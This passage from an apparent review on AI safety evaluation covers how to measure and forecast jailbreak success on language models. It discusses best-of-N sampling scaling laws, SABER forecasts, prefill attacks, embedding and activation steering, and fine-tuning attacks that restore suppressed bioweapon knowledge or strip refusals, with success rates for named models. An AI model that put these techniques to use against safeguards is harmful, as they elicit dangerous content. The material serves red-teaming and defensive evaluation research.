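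### Measuring rare answers cheaply

The first step of the method, estimating elicitation probabilities, can take a great deal of computation. If a prompt produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a tester needs tens of thousands of answers to measure that rate directly.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of samples needed by drawing them from an altered copy of the model. They change the copy's internal activations to make harmful answers common, then weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model is to write it than the copy. This gives the right probability on average, whereas the propensity bound, which uses the same weights, gives only a lower bound.

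This method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. In the reported tests, it matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed product.

The estimates also showed that harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so testing one wording is not enough to judge the risk. Angell and colleagues therefore use estimates from many requests, together with extreme value theory, to forecast the average and worst risk on requests they have not tested.

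### Where the power law comes from

The power law for best-of-N attacks is surprising at first. If each attempt on a request succeeds with a fixed probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues confirmed this exponential fall for individual requests in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), using data from the original best-of-N experiments.

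Their explanation is that an average over requests of very different difficulty can follow a power law even though no single request does. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001, and so on. After 10 attempts, 65% of the requests have not succeeded. This falls to 33% after 100 attempts, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes the remaining failures from one group and leaves the harder groups almost unchanged, so the share of failures halves. This is a power law with an exponent of 0.3, because 10^0.3 is about 2.

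Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the success rate follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). In the original experiments, the success rate for Llama 3 8B rose faster than a power law. The attack had succeeded on every request within the budget, so the tail of very hard requests that the law requires was missing.

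Forecasting is difficult because the success rate at a large N depends on the hardest requests, which a small test measures worst. If a request has p = 0.0001, 100 attempts at it will all fail 99% of the time.

Fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve creates further problems, as Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much more precise than others. The early part may also follow a different law from the later part. Suppose the share of failures after N attempts is 0.9/N^0.5 + 0.1/N^0.1. The first term is larger up to 100 attempts, but at 10,000 the second is over four times as large. A line fitted to the first 100 attempts would therefore predict too few failures at 10,000.

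Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate how difficulty varies across requests and calculate the curve from that. They also give more of the sampling budget to requests that have rarely or never succeeded. For a forecast of 1,000 attempts, their formula for the ideal allocation gives the most samples to requests with p near 1 in 2,000. Requests that succeed a quarter or three-quarters of the time need hardly any, because both will almost certainly succeed at least once long before the thousandth attempt.

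### SABER

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to jailbreaks. Its method, SABER, assumes that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. A small α means that many requests have a chance close to zero.

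The tester makes n attempts on every request and counts the successes. A program then finds the α and β that make these counts most probable. For large N, the forecast is

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Here 1 − ASR@n is the share of requests that have not succeeded after n attempts, and (n/N)^α is the factor by which this share shrinks. Feng and colleagues call this version "anchored" because it starts from the measured success rate, even if the fitted curve gives a different value at that point.

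They tested the forecasting method on the same 159 HarmBench requests, using all twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two graders. They used 100 attempts per request to forecast the success rate after 1,000. The twelve errors in the results table average 1.66 percentage points, which matches the abstract, but the introduction incorrectly gives 1.25.

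The baseline in this comparison had an average error of 12.04 points, but it was easy to beat. It used each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it treated every request with no success in 100 attempts as impossible.

Nine of SABER's twelve forecasts were too low, one was exactly right and two were too high. The largest error came from random letter changes on GPT-4.1-mini, where SABER predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. These tests cover only a tenfold increase. Many of the true success rates were also above 90%, which leaves little room for a forecast to be much too low.

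The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For random letter changes on Llama-3.1-8B, SABER used 200 attempts per request to predict that the success rate would reach 95% after 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484.

### Two forecasts from one starting point

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.3. SABER's forecast for 10,000 attempts is

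1 − 0.60 × (100/10,000)^0.3 = 1 − 0.60 × 0.25 = 85%

Now suppose that 30% of the requests can never succeed, perhaps because a filter recognises them in every form the attack can produce. The 60% that failed then consist of 30% that will always fail and 30% that may still succeed. If only the latter follow the law, the forecast is

1 − 0.30 − 0.30 × 0.25 = 62%

| Attempts per request | Every request can succeed | 30% can never succeed |
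|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 85% | 62% |
| 1,000,000 | 96% | 68% |

Both forecasts fit the same starting point. The successes in the first 100 attempts give some clues about which is right, because in practice the tester also has to estimate α from them. But the tester cannot use those attempts to distinguish requests with no chance of success from requests with a one in 10,000 chance.

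*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) allows for such a ceiling by multiplying the predicted success rate by a constant. The constant is hard to estimate. A confidence interval for α does not help, because it assumes that the formula is correct. If α were 0.25 or 0.35 instead of 0.3, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would be 81% or 88%, a much smaller change than the ceiling causes.

### When rankings reverse

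The attack that works best with one attempt may not work best with a thousand. On GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues compared random letter changes with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with a single attempt, but the letter changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, the letter changes had succeeded on 93% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75%.

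The ranking of models by safety can also change with the number of attempts. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to several small open models. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With random sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and after 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

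A similar effect can erase one defence's advantage over another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, tested two defences on the small model Gemma-2-9B. SAGE, which instructs the model to assess each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual attempts. A separate filter stopped 95.6%. After 100 attempts on each of 100 requests, 12 requests had succeeded against SAGE and 10 against the filter. SAGE's large lead on single attempts had disappeared, though the final counts are too close to rank the two defences.

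The reason is that the attack used one fixed prompt per request. The filter tends to give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, so its failures are concentrated in a few requests. With SAGE, the model writes a new assessment each time, so a persistent attacker only has to retry until it writes a bad one. When Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which removes most of this randomness, no request succeeded against SAGE on Gemma.

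### Does the exponent stay fixed?

The power law and SABER's formula both assume that the exponent settles at a fixed value. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes this, using a model from the physics of glasses. In this "trap model", the language model has to cross a barrier before it gives a harmful answer. The chance of crossing it in one answer is

p = e^(−A − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is the part of the barrier that belongs to the request, h is a part that changes with every random alteration of the prompt, and T is the temperature. Five numbers describe how A and h vary across requests and alterations.

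In the trap model, the logarithm of the success chance approximately follows a bell curve across requests. This implies far fewer extremely hard requests than SABER's Beta distribution does, so failures fall faster and faster as N grows.

Biroli found that the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Part of this rise is consistent with SABER, because a Beta distribution also produces a low exponent at first. But its exponent would then level off, and Biroli saw no sign of that.

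The trap model also forecast better. Biroli fitted it to at most 100 alterations per request on two small Qwen models and checked its forecasts against results from 10,000. Beyond the range of the fit, its forecast for the share of requests that had not succeeded was wrong by a factor of about 1.2 on both models, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta distribution. The difference hardly matters in practice for the smaller model, because the two forecasts separated only when fewer than one request in 1,000 had still not succeeded.

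There are other reasons for caution. Most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which a user cannot do, though a smaller test that changed letters instead supported the same structure. The models also had only 3 to 9 billion parameters.

The main automated grader was also unreliable. People checked a sample of the answers it had flagged from one of the models and judged only 14% of them harmful. For a stricter grader, the figure was 79%. Biroli repeated the forecasts with the stricter grader's labels, and the trap model still did better than the Beta distribution. The finding about the shape of the curve is therefore more reliable than any of the success rates.

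Biroli also explains why some curves seem to rise suddenly towards 100%. A test set has a hardest request, and once the attack begins to succeed on that one, the remaining failures fall exponentially with more attempts. In the earlier example, each harder group was half the size of the one before. If the group with p = 0.0001 held all the remaining requests instead, the share of failures after 100,000 attempts would be below 0.001% rather than about 4%. A tester could easily mistake the lack of harder requests in the test set for evidence that every harmful request will eventually succeed.

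If the exponent keeps growing, forecasts with a fixed exponent will be too low, which fits the errors of both SABER and the original power law. Requests that can never succeed bias forecasts upward. A tester who does not know which effect is stronger cannot call the forecast conservative.

### A forecast that missed its own data

Zhang and colleagues tried to extrapolate their results for SAGE beyond 100 attempts but gave up. Their attack had succeeded on 67% of requests for Llama-3.1-8B, 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and 15% for Gemma-2-9B, and these rates were still rising. To account for the many requests that had never succeeded, they combined SABER's Beta distribution with a group of requests whose chance of success is exactly zero.

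| Model | Measured at 100 attempts | Fitted curve at 100 | Fitted curve at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.0% | 18.9% | 21.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 15.0% | 9.3% | 14.4% |

For all three models, the curve predicted a lower success rate at 1,000 attempts than had already been measured at 100. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the poor fit to the mixture of requests, because a single Beta distribution could not describe both the requests that succeeded on nearly every attempt and the long tail that succeeded only rarely.

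This exposes a weakness of the anchored formula, which always passes through the last measured point. Anchoring can improve a forecast, but it also removes the visible mismatch that warned Zhang and colleagues, so anyone who uses it should check the fitted distribution separately. The result does not refute SABER, because Zhang and colleagues added the group with zero chance and chose the parameters by a simpler method than Feng and colleagues use.

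The small-test results that a forecast starts from can also be unreliable. When the researchers repeated the Gemma test with a different random seed and different hardware, 8 of the 100 requests succeeded instead of 15. Only about 20 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded in each run, so the number of different requests among them depended heavily on chance.

### What would make a forecast trustworthy

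The most convincing evidence for a forecast would be a correct forecast for the same system over a similar proportional increase in attempts. Someone who wants to forecast from 1,000 attempts to 100,000 can first use 10 of the 1,000 to predict the result at 1,000. If that prediction is wrong, there is little reason to trust the forecast for 100,000. Even if it is right, the curve may change after 1,000 attempts, so it is worth running all 100,000 on at least a few requests, preferably the hardest.

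The attempts also have to be different. In an early version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues sent the same prompt 100 times at temperature zero and got essentially 100 copies of one attempt. Each answer looked normal, so reading them would not have revealed the problem. They recommend reporting, for each request, the number of distinct answers divided by the number of attempts. A low figure may mean that the attempts were too similar, but it can also come from a filter that always returns the same refusal.

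The grader needs to be far more accurate for 10,000 attempts than for one, because false positives add up. They can also make the success rate appear to reach a limit when it hasn't. In the best-of-N experiments, the program stopped working on a request once the grader reported a success. If a person later rejected that success, the request counted as a failure even though the program had attempts left. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened.

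The risk being forecast also depends on what counts as a success. Llama-3.1-8B with SAGE gave a harmful answer to 67 of the 100 requests, but gave operationally useful details for only 24.

Several laws can fit the same small test, so a tester should report the forecast from each, including one with a ceiling. In the worked example this would give a range of 62% to 85%. Reporting either number alone with a narrow confidence interval would understate the uncertainty. If a test produced no successes, the tester has no curve to extend and can only put a confidence limit on the success rate.

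A forecast should also specify the distribution of prompts it applies to. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates the probability that a prompt from a stated reference distribution makes a model consume extreme amounts of resources. For jailbreaks, the forecast should specify the attack and assume that the attacker keeps using it unchanged.

In a real product, an attacker's chance of success may change from one attempt to the next. The operator may ban an account after 50 suspicious requests, which would make later attempts harder, or the attacker may switch to a better method. Most of the experiments above used bare models, and none forecast the success of attacks on a product that bans accounts. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new prompts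 arrive. The developer would still need to extrapolate, but could notice when users or attackers begin to send different kinds of prompts.

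## Giving the tester more control than a user has

Forecasts start from prompts that someone has already tried, so they can miss a prompt that works differently. Some evaluators instead give the tester powers that users lack, such as writing the start of the model's answer or retraining the model. As the five-prompt example showed, the tester's result is an upper bound on V(P) only if the tester can also do everything a user can and finds the worst result those combined powers allow.

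The table lists six things a tester might control, roughly from weakest to strongest, and what it would take for each to include every user prompt.

| Tester controls | Includes every user prompt if |
|---|---|
| System prompt | the tester may also choose the product's real system prompt |
| Earlier turns | the tester may plant any conversation that a user could reach |
| Start of the answer | the tester may try every opening of a given length |
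| Input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) | the vectors are unrestricted and the tester covers every prompt length |
| Internal activations | the tester may set all of them freely |
| Weights | no proof exists for short fine-tuning runs |

### System prompts and planted turns

A tester who writes both the system prompt and the user's message can use the product's own system prompt, and so can try any input a user can send. But running a standard list of questions under one permissive system prompt doesn't cover all of those inputs. A user with the right wording might still elicit more from the model under the real system prompt than the test did.

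In a real conversation the model writes its own turns, but a tester can write them too. The tester can therefore plant any history that a user could reach, which covers attacks that unfold over a conversation. Suppose that, after every possible history, the next answer shows the behaviour with probability at most v. A user who talks to the model for T turns then has at most a 1 − (1 − v)^T chance of seeing the behaviour. With v = 0.001 and T = 50, this limit is about 5%.

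Both powers enlarge a set of texts that was already too large to search. They can help a tester find bad behaviour sooner, but they don't make it feasible to establish an upper bound.

### Writing the start of the answer

In a prefill attack, the tester fixes the first k tokens of the answer and the model continues from there. For a given prompt x, the elicitation probability is an average over all the openings h that the model might have written itself:

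p(x) = sum over h of (probability of h given x) × (probability of the behaviour given x and h)

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so some opening makes the behaviour at least as likely as it was without a prefill, provided the judge sees the whole answer in both cases. This is guaranteed only for the best opening, which is why prompt 5 in the earlier example could do worse with the opening the tester supplied.

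This inequality has little practical use. For a single prompt, sampling answers directly is easier than trying every opening, and the result does not carry over to other prompts. If k is large enough for the opening to contain the harmful answer, the maximum is also close to 1 for any model, as with the request to repeat a harmful text.

In practice, testers try a modest number of openings. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 50 open-weight models with five variants of each of 23 kinds of opening. They used 179 harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attempt counted as a success only if two automated graders both marked it as one. The graders were given only the text the model wrote, so the prefill could not count as harmful.

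With all 115 prefills available, nearly every large recent model gave a harmful answer to almost all the requests. Qwen3-Next Thinking had the lowest rate, at 75%. As a baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still answered 83% of the requests, so prefills added little for that model, but most of the other large models refused far more often.

Success depended heavily on which opening the tester chose and where it was placed. On average across six models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on about 20% of requests, and the best kind of opening on 74%. On GPT-OSS-120B, prefills at the start of the model's reasoning succeeded on 25% of requests, while prefills at the start of the final answer succeeded on at least 99%. A tester who had tried only the first position would have greatly underestimated how often prefills could succeed on that model.

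Giving the tester more control did not always raise the success rate. Struppek and colleagues also tested copies of three models whose weights had been edited to suppress refusals. The edited copies got five tries per request, while the original models were tested with all 115 prefills. The edited copy of Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 78% of the requests, compared with 75% for the original. For Qwen3-Next Instruct, the figures were 92% and close to 100%, and for GPT-OSS-120B they were 98% and at least 99%. The unequal number of tries favours the prefills, but the comparison gives no reason to assume that editing the weights always draws out more than prefilling a few words.

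Prefilling does not reliably succeed more often than prompting either. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares prefilling with four prompt attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Prefilling succeeded 49% of the time and the best prompt attack 20%. After further refusal training, prefilling succeeded 13.5% of the time and PAIR, the attack in which a language model rewrites the request, 14.3%. That difference is within the margin of error, so prefilling no longer had a clear lead.

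Some companies let customers prefill answers through their APIs. For those products, prefilling is something a user can do, so a successful prefill directly raises the lower bound on V(P).

### Embeddings and how much room they give

A model begins by replacing each token with its embedding, a list of numbers from a fixed table. A tester who has the model's weights can skip the table and feed in any numbers. Every prompt corresponds to a sequence of embeddings, so the highest elicitation probability over all sequences of, say, 20 embeddings is at least as high as over all 20-token prompts.

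Embeddings vary continuously, so the tester can follow the gradient in small steps and avoid the jumps between tokens that hamper GCG. But this does not always lead to the maximum. Suppose an embedding were a single number and a model had three tokens, at 0, 1 and 2, with elicitation probabilities of 0.02, 0.30 and 0.01. Between the tokens, the probability has a small peak of 0.05 near 0.2 and a tall one of 0.90 near 1.5. The maximum, 0.90, is an upper bound for all three tokens. A search that starts at 0 stops at the small peak, and its result of 0.05 is not an upper bound because the token at 1 reaches 0.30.

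Even the true maximum may be far too high to be useful. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) explains why by counting bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 16 bits (log₂ 50,000), while a vector of 512 numbers, each stored with 16 bits, carries 8,192. (The paper gives the number of possible vectors as 2^2048, but its formula yields 2^8192.) Someone who controls the vector therefore controls about 500 times as many bits as someone who controls the token.

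Fort tested whether this room translates into control. The targets were strings of random tokens, and the attack succeeded if the model wrote the whole string exactly when it always took its most likely next token. The longest string that the attack could force about half the time, t, grew in proportion to the number of vectors under its control, a:

t = κa, with κ = dp / (χ log₂ V)

Here d is the length of each vector, p is the number of bits per entry, V is the size of the vocabulary, and χ is the number of input bits needed to fix one bit of output. On a model with 70 million parameters, κ, the number of output tokens one vector could determine, was about 24. When Fort replaced input tokens instead, forcing a single output token took about eight of them.

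Tokens were more efficient per bit, needing about 8 input bits to control each output bit, compared with 22 for vectors. Vectors give more control overall because they contain many more bits. Across eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion parameters, κ ranged from 24 to 128, and within one family it tended to be higher in models with longer vectors.

The resulting bound can be very loose. A model that always takes its most likely token gives one answer to each prompt, so the 50,000 possible one-token prompts can produce at most 50,000 different answers. There are 50,000^24 possible strings of 24 tokens, so one-token prompts can reach fewer than one in 10^108 of them. With one free vector, Fort could reach about half of the strings tried. A tester who used this result as an upper bound for one-token prompts would conclude that they might produce nearly every string, even though they can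 produce almost none.

In these experiments the attacker also supplies the text that the model writes, much as in the copying attack. Forcing a model to output a recipe this way would not show that the model had learned it. Che and colleagues cite Fort's work as an example of this problem, which they avoid by requiring each attack to work on many questions at once.

The gap in control between testers and users is narrower for products that accept images, because an encoder turns the image into vectors that enter the model alongside those for the text. Fort notes that in such systems, and in those that insert retrieved documents as vectors, inputs can bypass the token table. A user can choose the pixels but can't set the vectors directly, so they can probably make the model do more than a user limited to text could, but less than a tester who sets the vectors.

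### Changing activations

A tester can alter the activations that the model computes as well as its input. Someone who could set all the activations freely could copy those produced by any prompt, and so could make the model do anything a prompt can. The usual method, activation steering, is much more restricted. It adds one fixed vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to a layer's activations at every position. Researchers often obtain the vector by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set.

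Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. Prompts are countable, so their activations are separate points in a continuous space. Steering shifts one of these points, and a prompt could reproduce the result only if the shifted point landed exactly on another.

In their proof, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between a steered activation and a given prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. The function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of probability zero. They find weights for which the distance is not zero, so the two activations match with probability zero. They also show that a vector designed to force a match at one token almost surely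 fails to match at the next.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering is not evidence that a prompt could do the same. Their theorem alone does not establish this, because it is about exact internal states, not behaviour. The proof builds on earlier work showing that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activations, yet two wordings of a question often get the same answer. A prompt could also come close to a steered state without matching it, a possibility that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

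The theorem rules out that steered states include all prompt states. If the two never coincide, steering with a fixed nonzero vector reaches none of the states that prompts reach. Its success rate may be higher or lower than the best prompt's, and the proof doesn't establish which.

Mishra and colleagues gave the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct up to 64 examples of compliance before a harmful request. With 32 or more examples, the model often stopped refusing, as it does when its activations are steered. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew, so the two methods apparently get past refusals through different internal mechanisms.

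They also compared steering with a simple attack that makes the answer begin with one ordinary word. On six models, the simple attack succeeded on 77% to 99.7% of 572 harmful requests, and steering succeeded on at least 98%. The seventh model had undergone latent adversarial training, in which a model learns to refuse while an attacker perturbs its activations. On that model, the simple attack never succeeded, but steering succeeded on 91% of requests. The grader only searched the answers for certain phrases, so the success rates may include useless answers.

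The seventh model is the paper's main example of steering succeeding where a text attack failed. But one failed text attack is weak evidence about all prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues, who developed a targeted version of this training, measured a 3.3% success rate for PAIR on their own Llama-3-8B version and also found working jailbreaks by hand. The best prompt for such a model therefore has a success rate above zero, but how far above is unknown.

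### Sixty-five models with suppressed knowledge

Changing the weights is the most powerful intervention and the hardest to relate to prompts by proof. If any change is allowed, the model can be made to write any given text, so the upper bound is 1 for every model. A short fine-tuning run allows far less, and there is no proof that the behavior it elicits is at least as bad as what the best prompt would elicit. The case for using fine-tuning as a conservative estimate rests on experiments, chiefly those of Che and colleagues.

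The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tried to suppress its knowledge of biology that could help someone make weapons. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose specific knowledge, and saved eight versions from each. They added one model that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They tested these on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores about 25%.

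Five of the 11 attacks changed only the prompt. They were GCG, two other automated searches for added text, a version of PAIR, and a prefix written by hand. The other six tampered with the model:

- perturbing the input embeddings
- perturbing the activations of an inner layer
- deleting the 15% of weights that seemed least important
- fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia
- fine-tuning all the weights on biology papers
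- fine-tuning a small set of added weights on biology papers (a method called LoRA)

The attacks on embeddings and activations were limited in size, so they did not include all prompts even in principle. The table shows the accuracy of the original model and of the best version from five of the methods.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing suppressed | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
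| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 |

In tests that used only prompts, representation rerouting appeared to have removed nearly all the knowledge, but tampering brought most of it back. For six of the eight methods, a single fine-tuning step on 64 examples raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points. TAR resisted tampering best, but its models had trouble writing fluently, so the low score may partly reflect general damage to the models.

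Fine-tuning also took little compute, with at most a few dozen passes through the model compared with thousands for GCG. The paper states that every fine-tuning run took 16 steps or fewer, although its list of settings includes runs of 25 and 50 steps.

Che and colleagues compared the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers with the best of the five prompt attacks. Fine-tuning did at least as well on 64 of the 65 models. They then repeated the comparison with a prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers who had built the defences did not know the details of this attack. Fine-tuning did at least as well as it did on 60 of the 65 models.

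The paper's results show that fine-tuning tends to overestimate how vulnerable a model is to prompts, which makes the estimate conservative. One line in the paper's list of contributions incorrectly states that fine-tuning can be used to "conservatively over-estimate a model's robustness".

The attacks also have much in common. Che and colleagues tabulated the gain in accuracy from each attack on each model, then applied principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of the variation in a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across the 11 attacks, which could not have happened if the attacks had exploited unrelated weaknesses. A tester who knows how a model fares against a few varied attacks can therefore make a reasonable guess about how it would fare against the others.

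Perturbed embeddings, perturbed activations, deleted weights and harmless fine-tuning best predicted the success of prompts, as they all tended to succeed on the same models. The two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers outperformed prompts more often, but their results varied a lot, even between runs of the same kind. A tester would therefore choose fine-tuning on biology papers to estimate an upper limit on what prompts can do, and one of the other attacks to predict how well prompts will work.

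Tampering results also improved predictions of how the worst prompt attack would perform against unlearning methods left out of the calculation. With four attacks as predictors, the measure of fit rose from 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks to 0.83 when they could include tampering attacks. Tampering results did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

### Why the ceiling may not hold elsewhere

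The original model in the table is an exception. Fine-tuning reached only 0.71, because nothing had been suppressed and there was little to restore, while a prompt attack reached 0.75. The original is not one of the 65 models, so it does not affect the count of 64, but it shows that tampering can underestimate what prompts can elicit when the ability has not been suppressed.

Both searches in the comparison are also incomplete. The five prompt attacks give only lower bounds, because a better search might have found more. Che and colleagues required the same added text to work on every question, which prevents answer-forcing but handicaps methods such as PAIR that normally tailor the prompt to each request. Given what Nasr and colleagues achieved against published defences with adaptive searches, it would be rash to assume that 0.28 is close to the best that prompts could do against representation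 rerouting.

The count of 65 overstates the amount of evidence. Five exceptions among 65 independent models would be compatible with a true exception rate of up to about 17%. But 64 of these models are successive versions from eight training runs, so the uncertainty is greater. All 65 descend from one model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

Evidence about refusals is more relevant to most jailbreak questions than evidence about suppressed knowledge, but there is less of it. Che and colleagues tested nine variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight, but not on the ninth, which its maker had trained to comply with everything.

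The result changed when the researchers tested Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. Fine-tuning did not generally beat Cascade, although models that were weak against one tended to be weak against the other. The tampered models answered single messages, so this is partly a comparison between one message and a conversation. Even so, anyone who treated the fine-tuning result as an upper limit would have underestimated an attack that already existed.

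The ceiling may also fail because prompts and tampering work by different mechanisms. Across the 65 models, the success rates of prompt attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). Tampering attacks correlated more weakly with one another and with prompts. Che and colleagues see this as an advantage, because tampering adds information that another prompt attack would not. But if fine-tuning exploits a different weakness from prompts, a developer might fix that weakness and lower the fine-tuning result without making prompts less effective.

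A ceiling measured on one task may not be informative about the ceiling on another. Success in restoring WMDP-Bio scores did not strongly predict results on the UK AI Security Institute's own test of dangerous biological knowledge. A developer would need to repeat the tampering for each ability of concern.

### A ceiling that looks the same for every model

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) extended the tampering tests to more models in *TamperBench*. They applied nine attacks to 21 open models. Most of the models had no special protection, and five had published defences. For each pair of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and persuasiveness.

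The worst-case score exceeded 0.74 for every model, including those with defences. In a smaller set of runs, larger models were no safer. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83.

These scores come from a real search rather than a default recipe, which can make a large difference. In one test, Hossain and colleagues tuned the Booster defence against a weak fine-tuning attack that used few steps and a small share of harmful examples. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still scored at least 0.82. A tester who ran only the weak attack would have reported an estimate far too low to be conservative.

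The limit on lost ability matters too. When the researchers dropped it, the settings that maximised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under full fine-tuning also cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. Such a model complies with everything but may offer little useful help. This is also a concern when testers use fine-tuning to measure a model's full capability instead of its resistance to prompts.

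On models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the attack on embeddings raised harmfulness less than most kinds of harmful fine-tuning did, which qualifies the lesson from Fort's bit count. Embeddings have ample capacity to make a model output a text that the attacker already has, but a search for embeddings that produce new and detailed help did not fully use that capacity.

Hossain and colleagues ran no prompt attacks, so their results cannot show whether tampering achieves more than prompts do, but they do reveal a practical weakness of the approach. Among undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst-case scores all fell between 0.86 and 0.90. If these scores are ceilings on what prompts can do, they are so similar that a developer cannot use them to tell which model is harder to jailbreak. Che and colleagues could compare models because unlearning had suppressed the knowledge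 to different depths, whereas tampering removes refusals so easily that little difference between models remains.

### Prompts as a guide to fine-tuning

Jailbreak-tuning, which combines a prompt with fine-tuning, was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models in *TamperBench*. The attacker fine-tunes the model on examples that contain a jailbreak, a harmful request and a compliant answer, then uses the same jailbreak when questioning the trained model. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and tested it on models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

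The strongest versions scored 0.8 or more on StrongREJECT. The researchers also tried several well-known prompt attacks, including best-of-N sampling, on the same kinds of model without fine-tuning. These attacks scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the others. This fits the idea that fine-tuning gives a conservative estimate, at least for these prompts.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples alone was less reliable. It brought GPT-4o's score to only about 0.35, while adding a harmless instruction about writing style to the examples raised the score to 0.7 or more. A tester who had used only the harmful examples could not have been confident of scoring higher than the best prompt attack.

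Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that did more harm as prompts on an unmodified model tended to do more harm when trained into a model through fine-tuning. The correlation remained after they excluded jailbreaks that scored zero, but they caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well as prompts. If the correlation is confirmed, testers could use prompt experiments, which require no training, to choose which jailbreaks to train in, and so get closer to the worst case under fine-tuning.

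This evidence compares different jailbreaks on the same model. A developer could use a fine-tuning test to estimate a new model's vulnerability to prompts only if models that hold up better under fine-tuning also hold up better against prompts. Che and colleagues looked for this pattern among their nine models and found no clear correlation between how well models withstood fine-tuning and how well they withstood the five prompt attacks, though with so few models they could easily have missed one.

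## Removing refusals to find the capability ceiling

Models that look equally harmful after fine-tuning removes their refusals may still differ in the quality of their harmful answers. A model that complies with every request may be unable to do what the attacker wants, in which case no jailbreak would help.

### The inability argument

Let B be the behaviour of giving correct, usable help with a dangerous task. An answer shows B only if it complies with the request and is also right, so

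p(x) = compliance × accuracy

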